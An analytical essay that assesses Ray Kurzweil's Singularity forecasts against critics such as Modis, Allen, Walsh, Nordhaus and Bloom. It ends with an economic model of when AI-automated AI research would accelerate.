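Kurzweil thought reverse-engineering the brain would be manageable because engineers would not have to copy every connection. A full brain scan would fill thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome that specifies the brain's initial design holds only about 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word in 2001. The rest comes from growth and experience.

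*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) supports its timetable with the pace of brain research. It says that scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling in size about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that the book never estimates how many years this progress will take or compares it with the progress of hardware. Understanding of the brain could therefore grow exponentially and still come too late to meet the predicted date of 2029.

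AI developers have instead used artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Training starts with random connection strengths, then repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer and changes the strengths to reduce the error. A language model learns this way to predict the next piece of a text, and building one does not require scanning a brain. As of late 2026, no nanobot can do the scanning Kurzweil described.

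Kurzweil did mention something close to this route in 2001, as one of several possibilities. He wrote that developers might train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have computers read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil treats neural networks as an old idea that better hardware made practical. He recalls visiting the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a single-layer network, could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would solve the problem, though Rosenblatt had not yet tried this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks could not solve certain simple problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Many-layered networks became practical at scale only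 in the mid-2010s, after the 2.8 billion-fold gain in price-performance.

This history supports Kurzweil's view that cheap computing comes first and capable software follows, but it gives much less support to his way of dating the software. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so the total compute they can afford matters to them, and the point at which $1,000 buys as much computing power as one brain has no special importance.

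### Scoring the other predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and people have checked its predictions for the first two years in detail. In January 2010, Kurzweil himself wrote that 102 of the book's 108 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions and called 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that the prediction would come true within a few years. The first two groups together make up 86 per cent, a figure that became well known. *futurist predictions*, a blogger's comparison of forecasters, cites the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as someone who repeats it.

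In late 2012 the researcher Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check, which he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the same chapter into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people worked for him directly, and one of them rated all 172. A second group took part through Youtopia, a website for volunteers. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, which 34 assessors judged against the world as it stood that year.

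| Who scored | Year described | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Much of the disagreement about the predictions for 2009 is over what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also counts his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct, arguing that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. But he had said three-dimensional chips would be common, and he defends that prediction by pointing to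 image sensors and a few other products.

The science journalist John Rennie objected to this way of scoring in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie argued that if smartphones and tablets are enough to make that prediction true, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, because people could buy such devices in 2002. Rennie also cited a market survey that expected three-dimensional chips to make up only about 6 per cent of the non-memory market by 2015.

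The percentages also depend on how a scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, but complained that the second was trivial. Nobody has established what an informed guesser in 1999 would have scored. Armstrong considers even 30 per cent much better than chance for claims this specific, and calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, though the 2019 results are clearly worse.

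Armstrong's assessors were unanimous on only five of the predictions for 2019, and they rated all five false. Each concerned virtual presence or touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, but that his predictions about software do much better. Speech recognition and machine translation, for instance, had become good enough for everyday use only a few years earlier. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, many of his failed predictions for 2009 had also come true by 2020, so he often predicted the right developments too early.

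### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI is mainly about software, and it has fared better than most of his others. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, from about 2022, he said that after he published the date in 1999, Stanford held a conference of AI experts, who estimated on average that human-level AI would take a hundred years. He said a fifth of them thought it would never happen. By about 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2042, and after a newer poll Kurzweil concluded that "AI experts now agree with me".

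The forecasts agree less than they appear to, because Metaculus accepts predictions from anyone who signs up, not only experts, and passing the Turing test is different from reaching AGI. Still, the other forecasters moved their dates by decades while Kurzweil kept his.

Kurzweil's version of the Turing test is harder than most. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on detailed rules for a bet, now worth $20,000, on whether a computer will pass by 2029. Kurzweil told Fridman that a valid test should last for hours, with a judge who knows what computers find difficult. For example, he said, a language model of the time could work out that ten elephants have forty legs, then fail on the same question about eleven.

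The leading models of late 2026 are far beyond that. They do research-level mathematics and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kurzweil predicted in the 2024 book that to pass his test, a machine would have to hide much of its ability, since no person can solve every mathematical problem instantly. A model is now more likely to fail the test because it imitates a human poorly than because it lacks language or common sense.

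AGI is a stricter standard, and AI has not clearly met it. Models do best where someone can check the answer and are less reliable in long, open-ended work. But three years remain and progress has sped up recently, so 2029 is now a reasonable estimate, though most of the experts at Stanford would have said it was about seventy years too early.

Kurzweil deserves credit for the 2029 date, but its success is weak evidence for the curve he used to derive it. Computing ended up a hundred times more expensive than he projected, and brain scans played almost no part in AI's progress. AI reached its present level because companies spent heavily on compute and found training methods that made good use of it. A correct forecast for 2029 would therefore not, on its own, make a Singularity in 2045 much more likely.

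### Merging with machines

The 2045 date also depends on connecting brains to computers. Kurzweil told Fridman that this would begin in the 2030s, with a link between the cloud and the top level of the neocortex, where people do their thinking. He accepted that existing implants, including Neuralink's, were too slow for this, and expected people who cannot move or speak to use them first. In his 2024 book, he predicts that the nonbiological part added to the mind will quickly grow to thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and to millions of times by 2045.

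*Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that a few million to a few tens of millions of channels between brain and machine are required. Neuralink's implant, first placed in a person in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes. To reach ten million by 2045, that number would have to double about every nineteen months. This is nearly as fast as computing improves, but each new implant design requires brain surgery and clinical trials.

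More channels might not be enough. *Will our children become cyborgs?* points out that nobody knows how much a brain would have to change to handle the extra data, and suggests that even doubling a person's mental capacity is probably impossible. It also questions whether a human brain would matter at all at a billion times the capacity. Kurzweil would presumably reply that the brain and the added capacity grow together, but he has no working example yet.

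The wider economy doesn't show the acceleration either. *Halfway to the Singularity* tests the idea of ever faster progress against American productivity, which rose by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. Productivity statistics miss some improvements in quality, and these figures end before the current AI systems, which may change the trend. But they cover most of the period in which Kurzweil expected the pace of progress to double repeatedly.

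Kurzweil's 2045 date for humans merging with AI has much weaker support than his 2029 date for human-level AI. Very capable AI might speed up work on brain implants, or it might transform society by 2045 without any merger, which would fit Vinge's idea of the Singularity better than Kurzweil's.

### Living long enough

Kurzweil also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point after which medicine would add at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes. He now expects to reach it in about 2032, according to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026). People would still die of accidents, violence and infections. This forecast is separate from the Singularity, but he has a personal interest in both, since he is 78 and would be 97 in 2045.

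Kurzweil argues that biology is becoming an information technology. AI systems can search millions of molecules and simulate their effects, whereas laboratories could test only a few. He told Fridman that Moderna had designed its Covid vaccine in two days by simulating billions of sequences. But testing the vaccine took another ten months. Kurzweil expects simulation to replace most of that testing too, though he admitted that a whole body is harder to simulate.

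Escape velocity requires life expectancy to rise by a year every year, far faster than in the past. By Kurzweil's figures, life expectancy rose from 37 to nearly 80 over the last two centuries, or about a fifth of a year per year. Much of that came from preventing deaths in childhood, whereas the gains now have to come in old age. Researchers are testing drugs that act on mechanisms of ageing and ways to partly reprogramme damaged cells, but Gefen reports that most of this work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age rather than ageing as a whole.

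## Why exponential growth might stop, and what has sustained it

A Singularity in 2045 requires computing to keep improving exponentially for about two more decades. Most of Kurzweil's critics accept that it has done so until now, but give reasons to expect a slowdown. Some made their own forecasts, and enough time has passed to check these too.

### Curves that level off

The simplest objection is that exponential growth soon becomes absurd. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess extends Kurzweil's account of the years after 2000, in which one step of progress takes fourteen years and the next takes seven. If each step takes half as long as the one before, all the steps together take 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. But exponential growth doesn't shorten the steps that quickly. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive steps, each worth twenty years of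 progress at the 2000 rate, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

The physicist Theodore Modis makes a better objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve and that an exponential is only the early part of one. When an S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent higher, so nobody could confuse the two. Below roughly 7 to 10 per cent of its ceiling, he thinks, a process is too small to affect society much. He therefore estimates that a trend that has just begun to transform society has only about seven- to fourteenfold growth left.

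Computing has not followed this rule. Banks, airlines and the Apollo programme already depended on computers in 1969, yet by Kurzweil's figures the price-performance of computing rose 2.8 billion-fold between then and 2016.

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeats that a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. One of Modis's own examples shows how this can happen. Annual American oil production peaked in 1970 and then declined for decades, as it would if total output followed an S-curve. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by fracking, and annual production passed the old peak in 2018.

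Modis expects the whole chain to level off as one large S-curve. By his calculation, the steps in the chain get longer and larger until the middle of the large curve, then shorter and smaller. In his example, a labourer at a computer factory who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is about 87 per cent exhausted. Shorter paradigms, which Kurzweil regards as a sign of acceleration, could therefore mean that growth is close to ending. If so, the steps should also be getting smaller, but in computing they have not shrunk. Integrated circuits improved price-performance far more than relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors did.

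Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, adds that periods of slow growth separate one S-curve from the next. For chips, he later predicted a lull of about twenty years, with new S-curves starting around 2030. He thought the number of transistors on a processor could rise at most eightfold further. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold rise. Modis was therefore right that progress would slow, but he set the ceiling too low.

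### Where to put the ceiling

Modis's forecast for the internet was much less accurate. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the number of users and announced the end of the "internet rush". In 2012 he wrote that the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, and that the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent. He expected the rest of the world to go from 18 to 33 per cent in ten years. He suggested that Europeans would use the internet less because their societies accept less change, and pointed out that they own fewer cars and never went to the Moon.

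More than 90 per cent of people in both the United States and the European Union now use the internet. Worldwide, the number of users rose from about 2 billion in 2010 to more than 5 billion in 2022, about two thirds of humanity. Modis had expected a second wave of growth, but only after a decade-long lull.

Kurzweil replied that the number of users was the wrong thing to measure. It has to level off because there are only so many people, but the number of bits they send, or that a dollar buys, can keep growing. This is reasonable, but it also means a forecaster can often find either an exponential or an S-curve in the same technology by choosing what to count.

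Even with a good measure, it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. When Modis fits an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, growth is already flattening, but when he fits one to the past two thousand years, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700. He also says that population has reached 23 per cent of that ceiling, which would put the ceiling at only about 26 billion. His uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way is far too small to account for the difference between the two figures.

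Modis also compared an exponential with an S-curve over the history of the universe. He collected 302 events from 15 such histories and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the human genome. He defined the change each milestone brings as its importance divided by the time until the next. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, so milestones that come closer together mean faster change. The exponential he fitted to these data predicted the next milestones for 2009 and 2015, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve predicted the next milestones for 2033 and 2078.

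Two decades after he first published the forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones the exponential predicted by then had appeared. Their absence is evidence against the steepest reading of Kurzweil's history, though what counts as a milestone is a matter of opinion. Modis expected the S-curve's 2033 milestone to be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Many people would now count recent AI as a milestone, which would put it several years after the exponential's date and several years before the S-curve's. Modis admits that recent events always seem more important, and recalls someone telling him that Facebook mattered as much as the internet.

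Vinge commented on the same chapter that what matters is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. Progress that follows an S-curve would still lead to the Singularity in Vinge's sense if it leveled off above that point.

### Which technologies count

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil chose data points to fit the curves he wanted. In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points. He also asked whether Lanier really thought a calculating device from 1901 could offer better value than one from 2001.

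That defends the individual graphs but not the choice of which technologies to graph. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that plenty of technologies have violated the law and that Kurzweil leaves them out. Airliners, for example, fly no faster now than in the 1960s. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies, which excludes airliners but makes the law much less general than in his 2001 essay, where he said it applies to "all of technology".

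### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving but doubted that software would keep up. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument: human-level AI needs software, and the three ways to get it are to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

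They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their evidence from neuroscience, where closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more".

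Kurzweil replied in the same magazine with *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), arguing that Allen and Greaves confuse the number of parts in the brain with the amount of information in its design, which has to fit in a small genome. The brain repeats the same wiring patterns many times, so a researcher who understands one pattern understands the wiring of a great many neurons.

In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites an example of software progress from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A standard production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43 million-fold gain, faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example disproves the idea that software always lags behind hardware, but a single well-studied kind of problem can't establish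 a general rate of software progress.

AI then advanced by the third route, which Allen and Greaves had considered as unpromising as the others. Engineers don't fully understand the neural networks they train, let alone the brain. The complexity brake slows understanding, but developers turned out to need surprisingly little understanding to build very capable systems. The brake may still slow neuroscience, and so delay the merger of brains and machines that Kurzweil expects by 2045.

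### Diminishing returns

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) applies a similar argument to self-improving machines in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He supposes that each new generation of a system gains only half as much intelligence as the previous one gained. If the system's intelligence starts at 1 and grows by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, it never exceeds 2.

The conclusion depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is 90 per cent of the one before, again starting with ½, the limit is 6 instead of 2. Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink, but their sum has no limit. Diminishing returns can therefore slow growth without stopping it, and Walsh gives no measurement that would show which case applies to AI.

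He also warns that a faster mind is not necessarily a better one, adapting Vinge's remark that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is a good objection to forecasts based only on processor speed. It is weaker against Kurzweil's imaginary scientists, who can already do science and would do more of it each year.

Some problems remain hard even when computing power grows exponentially. If each extra town on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the shortest route, each doubling of computing power lets a planner handle only one more town. Walsh acknowledges that approximate methods usually do much better than this worst case.

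The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of Good's intelligence explosion assume rapid growth without enough evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, and a single slow step can hold up a whole process. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance in chess and Go.

How much this last point matters depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that each 400-point advantage multiplies a player's odds against an opponent by ten. If a player's rating rises linearly, those odds therefore grow exponentially. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence would likewise be linear on a logarithmic scale. Because intelligence has no known natural unit, critics and defenders can agree on all the data and still disagree about whether progress is slowing.

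### Cheap computing and the wider economy

Growth could also stop because people no longer want more of what is growing. Modis expects computing power to fall at least 25 powers of ten short of Kurzweil's most distant projections, mostly for lack of demand. He compares computing power to pocket calculators, which nobody wants to be any thinner.

In his blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin expressed this idea more precisely by considering what happens as computing gets cheaper. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is ½, halving the price raises purchases by 41 per cent, so total spending on computing falls by 29 per cent. If it is 1½, purchases rise 2.8-fold and spending grows by 41 per cent.

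If the elasticity is below one, computers keep doing much the same things at almost no cost, and their contribution to economic growth dwindles. If it is above one, digital methods take over a growing share of the economy, and each industry they take over starts to improve at the pace of computing. By Quiggin's figures, productivity in communications grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, until growth jumped to 70 per cent around 1990 in the parts that had gone digital. Quiggin called steady growth of about 3 per cent for the whole economy a knife-edge because it requires an elasticity very close to one.

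In 2005 Kurzweil thought the price elasticity of demand for computing was slightly above one. Spending on chips and data centres has since risen steeply, even as each calculation became cheaper. This fits an elasticity well above one for AI, although developers also found new uses for computing, which would have raised spending even if prices had not fallen.

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) looked for signs of such a takeover in economic statistics. His central question was how easily computing can replace labour and ordinary equipment. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing can speed up growth throughout the economy. If production always needs a certain amount of labour and equipment, as a restaurant needs cooks however good its booking system is, the parts that improve slowly hold back the rest.

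An economy approaching a singularity should show faster productivity growth, more capital for each unit of output and a larger share of income going to the owners of capital. Buyers should also spend a growing share of their money on products whose prices fall fastest. Most of Nordhaus's tests for these signs came out negative. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he put the threshold roughly a century away.

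These tests measure technology's effects on the economy, so they would detect an acceleration only after companies had reorganised around the new technology. His data also end before the current AI systems. The data are good evidence that the cheap computing of the previous fifty years did not transform growth by itself, but weaker evidence about machines that can do a researcher's or a programmer's job.

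### Keeping Moore's law on schedule

Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, calls Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's argument. According to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Moore told a conference of chip engineers that "No exponential is forever, but we can certainly delay ‘forever,’" as InternetNews reports in *Intel Co-Founder Wants to Delay ‘Forever’*.

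Chip companies and their suppliers had to coordinate to keep making transistors smaller. Each reduction in size requires new light sources, lenses, chemicals and design software, which a factory buys from many companies. These suppliers need to be ready at about the same time, because one that is two years early has no customers and one that is two years late delays everyone else. In the early 1990s, American chip companies began to publish a joint roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. For each year, up to fifteen years ahead, it listed how small the parts of a chip should be and what each stage of manufacturing would have to achieve. It marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach, so researchers could see where they were most needed.

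According to Mollick (2006), Moore's law helped make itself true because companies turned predictions based on it into production goals, and meeting those goals confirmed the law. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, took this explanation furthest when he called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Mollick also thinks the law is less accurate than its reputation suggests.

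Expectations seem to have affected the pace. The roadmap's early editions planned a new generation of chips about every three years. Companies trying to get ahead of their competitors began to deliver one every two years, and later editions set earlier targets.

But expectations could not overcome every physical obstacle. The roadmaps also projected that clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, would rise, but they stalled in about 2004 because faster chips ran too hot. One commenter on Quiggin's 2005 post noted that Intel's fastest processor was only about a quarter faster than its best from two years earlier. Machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light entered mass production more than a decade later than planned. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016, when few companies could still afford to build the most advanced factories.

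Kurzweil quoted Isaac's explanation and rejected it, arguing that Moore's law is one case of a deeper evolutionary process that drives all technology. His best evidence is that computing improved for decades before Moore proposed his law, and a chip roadmap can't explain the progress of relay machines and vacuum tubes. He says it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that by 2001 the industry was adding another million per $1,000 every day.

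Kurzweil also finds it remarkable that so much competition and human drama produces a smooth curve. In his answer to Allen and Greaves, he compares this to a gas, whose pressure follows simple laws although nobody can predict the path of any one molecule. The comparison is of limited help because chip engineers, unlike molecules, knew the forecasts and in effect adjusted their pace to match them.

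Isaac's account and Kurzweil's can both be partly right. Better tools and a growing market can explain why computing improved for a century, and the roadmap can explain why one part of it improved at a regular pace. Neither account covers how much work the progress took.

### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured that work in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide growth into two parts:

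growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate for chips is about 35 per cent a year, equivalent to doubling every two years with continuous compounding. To count researchers, the economists divided the total research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, though the spending also covers laboratories and equipment.

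Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining the growth in chip density took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Since the growth rate hardly changed, each researcher contributed only an eighteenth as much to it. Research productivity in chips fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. They found that it also fell in medical research and in research on crop yields. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the number of researchers had to double that often to keep growth constant.

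These figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra researchers mattered. Suppose that progress gets harder as chips become denser, at the rate implied by the 18-fold fall, and that the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level.

| Case | Researchers in 2014 (1971 = 1) | Growth per researcher in 2014 (1971 = 1) | Chip density in 2014 (1971 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress never gets harder, no added researchers | 1 | 1 | 3 million |
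| Progress gets harder, researchers increase | 18 | 1/18 | 3 million |
| Progress gets harder, no added researchers | 1 | About 1/4 | 1,100 |

Without the added researchers, chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as they were in 1991, and density would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two. The figures for chips imply an *r* of about 0.8 in the equation dW/dt = kWʳ, where *r* = 1 gives Kurzweil's steady exponential. The decline happened even though researchers in 2014 had far better computers and design software than those in 1971. Better tools helped, as the law of accelerating returns predicts, but not enough to make up for the harder problems.

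In Kurzweil's equations, rising spending speeds up growth that is already exponential, but in the data of Bloom and colleagues, the industry needed rising spending just to keep exponential growth at a steady rate.

The result depends on treating a constant percentage growth rate as constant output. An engineer who helped to raise density by 35 per cent in 2014 added far more transistors to each chip than one who did the same in 1971, so researchers became more productive if output is measured in transistors added. But Bloom and colleagues use the right measure for Kurzweil's forecasts, which are about percentage growth.

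The first two rows of the table would produce the same graph of chip density, so a smooth curve can't show whether the technology was improving by its own momentum or because companies kept hiring more people to overcome harder problems. The curve can support a forecast for the next few years, provided that whatever has been driving it continues. If hiring was the cause, chip density will grow more slowly when hiring slows. The number of research staff can't grow by 7 per cent a year for long once they make up a large share of the workforce, unless machines can do the research as well.

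## How AI could speed up AI research

Machines have already begun to do some of this research. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini language models, found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, as Whitfill and Wu report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The saving is small, but it makes the next model cheaper to train, and that model can be used to look for further savings.

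Earlier technologies have had feedback loops like this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, an example Kurzweil also uses. Yet chip companies still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep their growth rate steady, so whether AI research speeds itself up depends on how strong the loop is.

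### One turn of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) split the loop into parts and work out how strong it has to be. In their account, the loop starts when researchers use AI systems to look for better algorithms, such as a training method that needs fewer calculations. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. Developers then use the better algorithms and the compute they have to train a more capable model, which helps with the next round of research.

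Without help from AI, the process follows a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* were zero, a fixed number of researchers would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If *β* is positive, their percentage gains shrink as *A* rises, and growth stays steady only while *L* keeps growing, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

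### When each improvement is harder than the last

Good wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky gave a numerical version of the argument in 1996, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the most compelling case for a singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. They finish the first doubling in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the fourth takes three. Computing speed would become infinite after four years.

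The argument depends on every doubling taking the same two years of work. If each one takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, the faster machines exactly offset the extra work, and speed keeps doubling every two calendar years. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, so progress slows even though the researchers keep thinking faster.

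Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong, because the design work may get harder faster than the designers improve. Hutter accepts that diminishing returns could be an obstacle and expects physics to rule out a true infinity. But he points out that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the process could transform the world long before reaching them.

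### The threshold

Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of the loop in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same.

Existing algorithms directly affect the search for new ones, because researchers build on what they know but have already used up the easiest ideas. In Jones's model this effect is 1 − *β*. Existing algorithms also affect the search indirectly, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. The size of this indirect effect is the product of the elasticities of its steps. For example, if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.8 per cent, the indirect effect raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent.

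Progress in algorithms keeps speeding up without more people or compute if

direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The threshold is 1 because a growth rate is the amount added each year divided by the amount already there. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent but the amount added each year rises by less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls.

Two cases with made-up numbers illustrate this. In both, the direct effect is 0.4 and the effect of capability on discovery is 0.8. If the effect of algorithms on capability is 0.5, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and growth fades. If that effect is 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, and growth accelerates. In the table, both cases start at a pace that would double efficiency in a year.

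| Total elasticity | Growth rate after each doubling of efficiency | Efficiency after 5 years | Efficiency after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 14 times | 77 times |
| 1 | Stays the same | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.12 | Rises by 9% | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

At 1.12 the equation reaches infinity after about twelve years. No real process could do that, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

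Kurzweil's first model is exactly on the boundary. In this model, knowledge has no direct effect on the pace of learning, and the two proportional relationships each have an elasticity of 1, so the total is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. A loop is unlikely to have a total of exactly 1 by chance, so steady exponential growth probably depends partly on something outside the loop. For chips, the total (the exponent *r* in Ord's equation) is about 0.8, and the outside contribution came from a growing number of researchers.

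### Automation and acceleration

People often conflate the automation of AI research with self-sustaining acceleration, partly because "recursive self-improvement" can mean either. A note by Cunningham and Whitfill of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists the competing definitions. Some people use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and adds, "We are not there yet".

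A company could reach that point and still see its progress slow down. Suppose it automates all its research at once, and algorithmic efficiency starts doubling ten times a year instead of once. If the total elasticity is 0.8, the rate begins to fall immediately, but it takes about six and a half years to return to one doubling a year. By then, efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. These numbers are also invented, but they show that research below the threshold can still produce an abrupt change. Kurzweil's Singularity, which doesn't require infinite growth, might therefore not need self-sustaining acceleration.

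Self-sustaining acceleration may not require full automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that Jones-type models represent research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. It is implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

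For AI research to keep accelerating, AI's capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. When every task is indispensable and people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can become at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks and has less time for each. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit even though the share of tasks that AI can do never quite reaches 100 per cent, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough.

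### How strong the loop is now

To find out where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so each doubling of effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency. They also estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency or compute raises the index by about seven points.

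The growth in research effort has come mainly from hiring people and buying chips. For progress to sustain itself, better AI has to provide that growth instead, so the seven points gained in a year must be enough to triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

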